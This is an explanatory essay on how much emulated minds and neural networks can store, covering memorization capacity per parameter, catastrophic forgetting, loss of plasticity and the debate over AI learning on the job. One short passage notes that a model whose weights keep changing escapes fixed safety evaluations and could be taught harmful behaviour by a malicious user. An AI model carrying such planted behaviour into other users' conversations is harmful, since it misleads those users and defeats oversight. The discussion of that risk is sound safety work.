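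Hanson also points out that machine-learning systems trained in one domain are usually harder to train in a very different one. If artificial networks can lose some of their ability to learn, an em might too, even without wear on its tissue.

### The repeating tape loop

Vinge thought that even a mind that never wore out would eventually reach the limit of its capacity. Unless that capacity grew, he wrote, the mind would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person after a few thousand years.

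A mathematical argument supports something like this. A memory of three bits can be in 2^3, or eight, different states. Suppose it belongs to a machine that receives nothing from outside and always moves from a given state to the same next state. Within eight steps, the machine must return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it will repeat the same sequence forever. With N bits, it must start repeating within 2^N steps.

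That number is enormous for a mind. Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits, and 2 to the power of a billion has about 300 million digits. The complete state of an emulation would contain many more bits. A machine taking 10^15 steps a second for ten billion years would take about 3 × 10^32 steps, which is fewer than the number of states in a memory of only 110 bits.

The loop could begin much earlier than the maximum. If each state led to a randomly chosen next state, the machine would typically start repeating after about 2^(N/2) steps, though for a billion bits that number still has about 150 million digits. A real em would also talk to people and read the news, and it would not be forced into an exact loop because new input can lead the same state to a different next state.

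Vinge's figure of a few thousand years must therefore be based on something other than counting states. Vinge gives no calculation, but forgetting could produce a looser kind of repetition. Suppose a mind learns the same amount every year and loses 5 percent of what it knows every year. Its knowledge levels off at 20 years' worth of learning, because at that point it loses as much each year as it gains. It gets within 5 percent of this level in about 60 years. Over the next thousand years, it can keep learning new things, but its total knowledge can hardly grow.

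People don't forget at a constant rate, and they keep well-practised knowledge for much longer. Still, the example shows how learning can level off while most of the storage is empty. At 10 bits per second, an em would need around two million years of its own time to take in 50 terabytes, Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the brain. Long before then, it might study chemistry at the age of 200, forget most of it by 400 and have to study it again.

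### Growing into someone else

Vinge's remedy is for the mind to grow. The raw experience would take little storage. At the human rate of intake, a thousand years of it would come to about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. But a recording becomes knowledge only when the mind connects it with the rest of what it knows, so the network that makes those connections would have to grow as well.

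Vinge wondered what "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown vastly could have with its original self. The later mind would contain everything the earlier one was, and much more.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers gives a reason to think that a person could survive uploading. If surgeons replaced 1 percent of someone's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, it is hard to believe that any one operation would kill the patient, and if none did, the patient would survive all hundred. Chalmers extends this argument to a mind that engineers upgrade one part at a time. He thinks it is reasonable to hold that the original person survives if each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

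One reply is that survival may come in degrees. Removing a single grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Chalmers acknowledges this reply but finds it plausible that the person survives gradual replacement. He also compares each stage with the next, while Vinge is worried about the difference between the first stage and the last. Most people count adults as the same people they were as toddlers, despite having little in common with them, but a mind that had grown for ten thousand years would be much harder to count as the same person. The dispute affects whether the original person gets to enjoy the extra knowledge, but not how much a grown mind could learn.

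### Copying, enlarging and editing

Copying is the simplest way to save time on learning. Kaj Sotala points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) that a person typically needs two or three decades to start productive work, while a copy of a trained mind could start at once. Hanson expects employers to train many ems in different ways and then copy the most successful. The ten years of study would happen once for each skill, however many workers needed it.

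But no copy would know more than its original, and a copy of a rigid mind would be just as rigid. Restarting from an earlier copy would restore flexibility but lose everything learned since. The same trade-off applies within a single day. Sotala describes a proposal to save an uploaded mind while it is rested, delete it when it tires and start again from the saved version. Hanson expects similar short-lived copies to do most of the work of uploaded minds, cutting costs by a factor of two or three. Whatever such a copy learns from its task is lost, because nobody keeps the copy.

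Enlarging the em would address the limits more directly. Sotala suggests that extra computing power could act like a bigger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once. Part of the evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But those brains grew to their size, whereas an engineer would have to connect new neurons to a fully developed brain. An external memory would be easier to add, but an em that had to read it like a book would take in its contents no faster than before.

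Editing could also help with forgetting and rigidity, but only if people knew what to edit. Better algorithms can matter more than faster hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the programmers who improved those algorithms understood them. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when uploads arrive, so people will be able to make only a limited set of useful tweaks. Sotala agrees that uploads may be harder to modify than an AI designed to be easy to understand.

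An em that didn't understand how its mind worked could still try to improve it by trial and error, making thousands of copies, changing each one slightly and seeing which learned best. Its speed would help greatly, because ten years of watching for side effects would take less than four days of ordinary time. But by many accounts the copies would be people, so deleting those that turned out badly would raise a moral objection. Sotala concludes that most of the advantages beyond speed and copying depend on how easy minds are to modify, but leaves open how easy that will be.

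### Why merging is hard

If uploaded minds could merge, one copy of a mind could study law while another studied chemistry, and the two could then become a single mind that knew both. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine doing this through artificial connections between brains. A few connections might only improve communication, but enough of them might turn two minds into one, the reverse of surgery that separates the halves of a brain.

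Learning chemistry changes a great many synapses, many of which also serve other knowledge. Two copies of the same scan would start with matching synapses, so an engineer could see how each had changed, but combining the changes would still be difficult.

In a simple example, a signal passes through two synapses in a row, each of which multiplies it by 1. Both copies learn to double the signal, one by raising the first synapse to 2 and the other by raising the second to 2. If the engineer adds both changes together, the merged mind wrongly multiplies the signal by 4, even though the copies learned the same thing. Averaging gives 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is much closer. But if only one copy had learned to double the signal, averaging would give 1.5 and lose half of the change, while adding would give the correct 2. The right method depends on what each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses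 contributes to the whole.

Merging two different people would be harder still. Their brains are wired differently, so most synapses in one have no counterpart in the other. The pattern of activity that represents an enzyme in one brain could represent something else in the other, or nothing. Someone would first have to work out a translation, perhaps by recording both brains while the two people thought about the same things. Hanson thinks ems could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That might convey a passing thought, but a chemist knows thousands of things that he or she isn't thinking about at the time.

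Sotala suggests that minds could share a self-contained skill as a module. This seems more promising for touch-typing than for medical judgement, which draws on much of what a doctor knows. Engineers face related problems when they combine separately trained artificial networks. If merging failed, the chemist could still teach the lawyer in the ordinary way. The lessons might take only days of calendar time, but the lawyer would experience them as years of study.

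### How close is an emulation?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even convincingly emulated a worm's. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (Asterisk, 2025) reported that it was still open, partly because researchers lacked data from living worms.

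Researchers have advanced faster in mapping the brain's wiring than in recording its activity. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, tracing the wiring cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may cost about $1 by 2030. At that price, a complete human map would cost on the order of $100 billion. But as of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no one had individually recorded at least 95 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The report's nearer targets are fruit flies and zebrafish larvae, which have fewer than a million neurons. The Allen Institute estimates in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that a human emulation is a few decades away.

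To learn, an emulation would need more than a map of the brain's connections. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls for better ways to infer how neurons and synapses function from their structure and molecules, because scientists can map far larger brains than they can record. The project's minimum standard for an emulation requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a variety of cell types and activity on the timescale of nerve impulses. It does not require synapses that change with experience, so an emulation could meet the standard and retain old memories but be unable to form lasting new ones.

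## How much knowledge can a neural network hold?

The storage capacity of an artificial network is much easier to measure than a brain's. Researchers can train a network on random facts and count how many it reproduces, but they can't run this experiment on a person for a lifetime.

The facts have to be random because a network can often predict text it has not memorised. One that completes the phrase "once upon a" may have memorised a particular fairy tale, or may have learned how English stories begin. No rule predicts a random sequence, so a network that reproduces a long one must have stored it.

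Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Picking one item from 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the network assigns some probability p to the whole sequence, and anyone with access to the network could then write the sequence down in log2(1/p) bits. The saving is what the network has stored:

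stored bits = 704 − log2(1/p)

A negative result counts as zero. If the network gives each correct token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains per token, or 64 bits in all, so the network has stored the other 640 bits.

The researchers add up the stored bits over all the sequences and repeat the experiment with more data. The network's capacity is the level at which this total levels off. In one test, 197,000 trainable parameters stored 620,000 bits of a dataset that contained 1.4 million. With four times as much data, they stored 653,000 bits, only 5 percent more.

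### Between one and four bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *How much can language models memorize?* They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the storage for each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate by less than a tenth, to 3.83 bits.

Random tokens are not much like knowledge, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies instead in *Physics of Language Models*. A program gave each imaginary person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These details, not counting the name, amount to about 47.6 bits per person. Networks with between a million and half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After a little further training, the networks could also answer questions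 about the people, so they had done more than memorise the wording.

Other researchers have since tried different material. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on short sums with random answers. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random three-part facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest network that could learn all of them. Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers attach to a finished model to teach it something new.

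| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random sequences | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random three-part facts | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | Invented biographies | 2 |
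| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to sums | 0.8 |

The estimates differ partly because the networks were trained for different lengths of time. Tan and colleagues measured capacities 14 to 34 percent lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, and the figures were still rising slowly in the longest runs. Capacity also depends on where the weights are. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 50 percent more in the layers that process each token separately than in the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. Song and Ye's low figure comes from two-layer networks in which only the last token of each example held anything to store, but it isn't clear which feature of the set-up lowers it.

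Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they used too little training and tuning. In their experiments, the width of the network had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the network also needs a table with one row for every person or place, and in the largest test this table held 99 percent of the parameters. When the table is included, capacity levels off at about 2 bits per parameter, similar to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

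### A trillion parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters can hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 250 gigabytes, enough for the invented details of about 40 billion people, ignoring their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a network with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

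Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits from ordinary life. The trillion-parameter network appears to hold 3,600 times as much, but that is the most it can hold after extensive repetition, and Landauer didn't estimate a maximum for people.

Comparing upper limits reverses the result, making the brain's capacity 25 times the network's. The brain's 50 terabytes came from counting the possible strengths of every synapse. The closest equivalent for the network is the total size of its weights, which is 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. However, the network can use less than a quarter of its 2 terabytes for memories, and the usable share of the brain's 50 is unknown.

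### Judging a model's size by what it knows

Companies rarely disclose how many parameters their best models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model can recall. The test has 1,400 questions on facts such as a minor museum's founding year or a little-cited computer scientist's research field. Reasoning hardly helps with these. It might narrow the founding year to between 1500 and 2025, but identifying the right year still takes about 9 bits of information, which the model must have stored.

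Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its score, which gave about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a likely range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is several times smaller than the one for Opus 4.6, probably because Opus 4.8 declines more often, so for cautious models the estimate is only a lower bound.

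Li's more important result for the question of limits is that newer models showed no clear improvement in the number of obscure facts that a model of a given size could recall. The comparison covered 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. By one estimate, the size of model needed for a given level of reasoning halves every three and a half months. Better methods have therefore improved how well a model of a given size reasons, but apparently not how many facts it can hold.

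### What happens when the network is full

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on more text than they could memorise. Until a network was full, it stored details of particular passages. After that, it kept less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better, because a general pattern takes up less room than thousands of separate examples. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues made a similar argument about tight limits in brains.

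Song and Ye's experiments show how much less a network can need to store when it learns a rule instead of memorising answers. Their networks learned division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. With 113 numbers on the clock, a training set containing half of all possible problems has 6,328 of them. Memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits, whereas a network that finds the rule can answer those problems and the other half too.

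But a network can find a rule before it runs out of room. Song and Ye found that some small networks generalised at once, even though they could have memorised every answer. Larger ones often memorised first and learned the rule much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that larger networks memorise faster, so they memorise first if the rule takes longer to learn. Lack of space favours general patterns, as does anything that makes them quicker to find.

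Connections between facts can also save space. If Anna is Ben's sister, then Ben is Anna's sibling, and a network that has learned that being siblings goes both ways need not store both facts. Basareh and colleagues found that well-tuned networks could learn datasets with such regularities at a smaller width than random datasets of the same size. With less careful tuning the advantage disappeared, so the networks did not find these connections automatically. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), the same facts competed for space in a network of 35 million parameters when they were written both as biographies and as questions with answers.

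A birthday or a museum's founding year can't be worked out from a rule, so a full network can store it only by losing something else.

### How often must a fact appear?

A network with plenty of room can still fail to store a fact it has seen only a few times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to reach 2 bits per parameter. A web crawl may mention that Washington is the capital of the United States a million times, but an obscure chemist's employer only once.

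Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, tested how well a network learns rare facts in a more realistic setting. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained a network of about 40 million parameters on it. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The network rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

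How many times a network must see a fact to store it depends on the network and its training text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models remembered a passage better when it made up a larger share of the training text, and could forget it if it stopped appearing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when useful facts appeared 100 times each but made up only an eighth of the training text, the network stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the irrelevant text. Marking the useful text with a special label raised this to half.

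Today's leading models have largely overcome this problem for well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored each fact by showing it the original passage up to the missing answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without time to reason first, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25 to 33 percent of them. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. For these facts the limit is recall rather than storage, much as students can recognise answers they cannot produce unaided. Wikipedia is an easy case, though, because developers value it highly as training material and many other websites repeat its contents.

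### The price of another fact

Engineers can add parameters to a neural network to increase its capacity roughly in proportion, whereas a brain cannot add synapses whenever a person has more to learn. At 2 bits per parameter, storing one invented person's details takes about 24 parameters, or 48 bytes if each parameter is 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a trained network's weights to 8 bits halved the space without measurable harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

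Training a network on facts takes more resources than storing them. In one run, Allen-Zhu and Li showed a network 10 million people's details 1,000 times each. This took 64 Nvidia A100 chips eight and a half days, or about five seconds of one chip's time per person. The computation per person also rises with the size of the network. Storing twice as many facts takes twice as many parameters and twice as much training text, so the total computation quadruples if every parameter takes part in processing every token.

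Designers can avoid much of this increase by dividing the network into "experts" and using only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested networks with 32 experts, which used under 9 percent of their parameters at a time and lost less than a quarter of their capacity. Lower-precision arithmetic is a less reliable way to save computation. Lu and Zhang found that 4-bit training on web text required about one and a half times as many exposures to teach the same facts, although the network's average prediction error rose by only 2 percent. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, restricted most weights to three possible values. With a standard training schedule, their largest network of this kind ended up with 6 percent of the knowledge of an ordinary one. The network had learned much more than that before losing it later in training, and a different schedule raised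 the final amount more than fourfold. The cause was therefore unstable training, not a lack of capacity.

The limit on storage has risen a lot. A network still holds only a few bits per parameter, but a company can raise the total by paying for a larger network, and storage is cheap enough that today's largest models already have more capacity than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. Rare facts are still hard to store because a network needs to see them repeatedly during training. Developers can supply some of that repetition artificially. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, the extra versions took up almost no additional capacity. Developers can also leave rare facts out of the weights and let the model look them up in its context window or an outside database.

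## Can an artificial mind go on learning without forgetting?

A doctor goes on learning long after medical school, but a language model usually stops when its developers release it. They freeze its weights, so anything a user teaches it about a new drug is lost by the next conversation unless another system saves it. The network usually has the capacity to learn more, but training it on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means learning from new experience after training without that damage.

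### Why new learning overwrites old

Each weight in a network helps produce many answers, so changing it to correct one answer also changes others. Suppose a tiny network must predict how much of a drug reaches a patient's blood. The right answer is 3 units if the patient takes the drug with grapefruit juice and 1 unit without it. The network has one weight for the drug and one for the juice, and its prediction is the sum of the weights for whatever the patient took.

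Training compares the network's prediction with the right answer and divides the correction equally between the weights that produced the prediction. The drug weight and the juice weight both start at zero, and a lesson on patients who drink the juice raises each to 1.5. The next lesson covers only patients who avoid the juice. The network predicts 1.5 units for them, which is too high, so training lowers the drug weight to 1.

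| Latest lesson | Drug weight | Juice weight | Prediction with juice (correct: 3) | Prediction without juice (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With juice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Without juice | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| With juice again | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Without juice again | 1 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1 |

The second lesson made the first answer wrong, but this error did not enter the calculation because the lesson included no patients who drank juice. The network could have stored both facts, since weights of 1 and 2 would give both correct answers. Alternating the lessons moves the network closer to those weights, and each further pair of lessons halves the remaining error.

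Making the weights harder to change would protect the old answer but make the new one less accurate. If the second lesson had moved the drug weight only halfway, to 1.25, both predictions would have been wrong by a quarter of a unit. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes this as a tension between stability, or maintaining performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data.

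Brains face the same trade-off, and many neuroscientists think they manage it with two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus records an event after a single experience, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and holds general knowledge. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent events so the cortex can absorb them gradually, mixed with older material, much as alternating lessons helped the tiny network. In rats, cells that fire in a certain order as the animal runs along a track fire again in that order while it sleeps. Rats also learn mazes less well if experimenters interrupt the bursts of activity that carry this replay. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can hardly form new memories of events, but they keep many from long before the loss. Learning through replay is slow, and people still forget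 a great deal.

Engineers can copy it by mixing old training examples with the new ones. When there is a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on everything, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). This prevents forgetting but takes more computation as the data accumulate. A company that started with no data, received the same amount every month and retrained each time would process 78 months' worth in the first year instead of 12.

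### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity and no longer learn new tasks well, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired up 1,000 kinds of object to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder, so a lasting decline in accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

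In the early tasks, the network classified up to 88 percent of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did at best slightly better than a linear network, a much simpler model that adds up weighted pixel values. With some settings, it did worse than the linear network.

In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five at a time, and kept practising the earlier kinds as it went. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after about 40 kinds it was less accurate, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. A simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error fared worse. It improved for about 3 million time steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every attempt, even though the floor had never changed.

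Many of the arithmetic units in these networks had become almost inactive or had come to duplicate one another, and the weights had often grown large. So Dohare and colleagues tried replacing a few units during training. Their method scores each unit by how active it is and how strongly it affects the next layer. Every so often it picks the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb the network's existing answers. The method won't replace a new unit for a fixed number of updates, which gives the unit time to become useful.

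In a layer of 512 units, this meant about one replacement every 200 updates, which was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of image. Penalising large weights also worked on ImageNet, where the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The rigidity therefore came from the standard way of training, and artificial networks need not share it. These results give only limited support to Hanson's prediction that emulated minds would become rigid with experience, because a small change to the learning rule prevented rigidity here.

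Resetting units doesn't solve forgetting, though, and may sometimes add to it. The score is a running average in which activity from 69 updates ago counts half as much as the latest. A unit that matters only for a subject missing from recent training could therefore score low and be reset. The experiment with 100 kinds of image could not show this, because the network was still being trained on all the earlier kinds.

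### Do larger networks stay flexible?

Those networks were tiny compared with modern language models, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy.

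Every size eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest models declined after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. Before that, practice in other languages had made the larger models better at picking up a new one. The changes were small, mostly a few percent or less, but the point at which decline began followed a fairly regular pattern:

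T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, excluding the table that represents the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can train on before its performance starts to decline. Doubling P multiplies T by 2^0.8269, or about 1.8, so the protection per parameter falls slightly as models grow.

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits with earlier work. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) found that models of that size became harder to adapt to new tasks after more than 2 trillion tokens. For a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, 36 times as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The second figure is a guess about networks 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. If it is even roughly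 right, the largest models are far from losing plasticity as developers train them today, but a model that learned from millions of users every day could still reach that limit.

How suddenly new material arrives may also matter. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, whereas the world often changes gradually. The word "sick", for example, picked up the slang meaning "cool" while keeping its old one. When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next, by averaging the two tasks' images or answers or by slowly changing the mix of examples, networks stayed able to learn for longer. They argue that good weights for the old task are close to good weights for a slightly different one, so training can follow the change step by step, but that it may get stuck in a poor solution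 after a sudden switch.

Abrupt change can't be the whole cause, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw a decline, though a slower one, in models trained on all eight languages mixed together from the start. A model with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens of mixed text to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time. They also looked for an internal cause but found none that fitted every model. In one network, more than 95 percent of the units in a single layer were nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity without any steady rise in inactive units.

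### Changing the weights

Developers can let a trained model use new material by changing its weights, putting the material in its context window, or storing it elsewhere for the model to look up. Changing the weights is closest to what a brain does, but it can make the model forget things it learned earlier.

It also needs more data than one person's work supplies. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the successful products of this kind all teach one model the same thing across many users. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day which suggestions people accept. Patel knew of no product that trained its model's weights to learn different things for different users.

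Self-distillation is one proposed way to get more out of a single session. Suppose a model has spent a week on a company's accounts, and its context window now holds everything it found out. Engineers give a similar problem to a fresh copy with none of that context. They adjust the copy's weights so that its predictions for each token move towards those of the experienced version. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, and the copy gets feedback on every token instead of one mark at the end. Patel expects the updates to be small and targeted, so that they disturb little else. But in the grapefruit example, a small change to one weight spoiled an old answer. The copy would also inherit any wrong conclusions the experienced version had drawn.

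Separate weights for each customer would be expensive to run, because a chip works efficiently when it handles many requests with the same weights at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel estimates that a large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that a person who is the only user of a set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. Large companies could generate enough requests. For other customers, adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier, would avoid much of the cost if they could hold enough of what the model learned.

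A model whose weights keep changing also needs repeated safety checks. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many current methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a fixed model. If the weights changed every day, last month's tests might no longer apply. A malicious user could also try to teach the model something harmful that it would then carry into other people's conversations. Developers might therefore hold back updates even when the learning worked.

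### Making the context window longer

A model can use new material in its context window immediately, without any change to its weights, so nothing gets overwritten. Some people think continual learning may be unnecessary for this reason. They argue that if a new employee becomes useful after six months, perhaps a model could do the same by keeping six months of work in its context window.

The main drawback is the memory required. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token to refer back to. For Llama 3 70B, Patel puts these at 320 kilobytes per token. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so it would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up. A 40-hour week of video would need about 13 terabytes. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights amount to 0.075 bits of storage per training token, about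 35 million times less than each token takes up in the context window.

Longer texts also require more computation. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Newer designs skip many of the comparisons or compress the stored results, which makes longer windows practical but risks losing a detail that matters later.

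Models also use long texts unevenly. In tests in 2023, they often missed a passage in the middle of a long text that they would have used near the beginning or end. Newer models cope with much longer texts, but performance still tends to fall as the window fills. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle. If so, more training on long texts should help, though long examples are expensive to process and records of whole projects lasting months are scarce.

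Coding agents can already work beyond the limits of their context windows by summarising the session so far and continuing from the summary. Patel reported in 2025 that Anthropic's agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. A human employee might also forget the reason, but would probably remember that there was one.

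### Looking things up

An outside store can be as large as the budget allows, and adding a document to it leaves everything else intact. It can hold company records, past conversations or notes that the model writes for itself. The model searches the store and copies what it needs into its context window, so the difficulty becomes choosing what to search for rather than retaining the information.

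Suppose a patient complains of headaches, and a note from two years earlier mentions a job in a badly ventilated garage. The cause could be carbon monoxide, but a search for "headache" wouldn't find the note. A doctor who remembered the patient might make the connection without searching. A search is also more likely to miss something when a task needs several documents. If it finds each document 90 percent of the time and the task needs five, it finds all five only 59 percent of the time.

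The newsletter Interconnects argues that continual learning, as Patel describes it, is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model with good access to someone's files and past work wouldn't have to change its weights, but it would still have to be taught which of that material to use.

Patel's main counterexample is learning the saxophone. One student tries to play, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, who has never touched the instrument, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes get, no student will play well at the first attempt. The example is persuasive for the saxophone because almost none of the skill can be written down. It is less persuasive for office work, because people already pass on much of that work in documents and an AI agent can practise for hours within a session before it has to perform. Notes can probably teach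 an agent a company's filing rules but not its sense of humour, and most jobs are somewhere in between.

### How serious is the problem?

Patel first made this case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help with essays. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and found no way to make them improve with practice, whereas the podcast's human editors had become very good by noticing small things over many months. Patel called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

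Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle, while Amodei was more hopeful. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought Patel was describing a difference of degree. In his view, people at work notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could do the same for a model. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of on-the-job learning was what held models back in most work. In software, they still fell short of what people could do in three hours, which is too little time for people's advantage to come from months of learning on the job.

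A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, objected to the date instead, arguing that once AI could do most programming, it would speed up research so much that flexible learning would arrive within the year. The co-author gave a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028.

Patel resisted this argument at first. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He thought it very implausible that automated researchers who lacked this ability would invent it.

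By November 2026 Patel had come round to much the same view as *AI 2027*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason was that AI was already speeding up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR had found that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the gain to AI. The other reason was mathematics, where models had solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, though they showed little sign of being able to ask deep new questions. Patel thought AI research rewards the same strengths, because a researcher can try many combinations of known ideas and measure which ones work.

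In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". The best systems of late 2026 can work on a hard problem for days, get better at it as they go and leave notes for the next session. They still can't turn six months of varied work into lasting skill, as a competent employee does, unless their developers train them again. Patel did not conclude that models could learn on the job, but revised an earlier estimate of how soon automated AI researchers would remove this weakness, even though those researchers share it.

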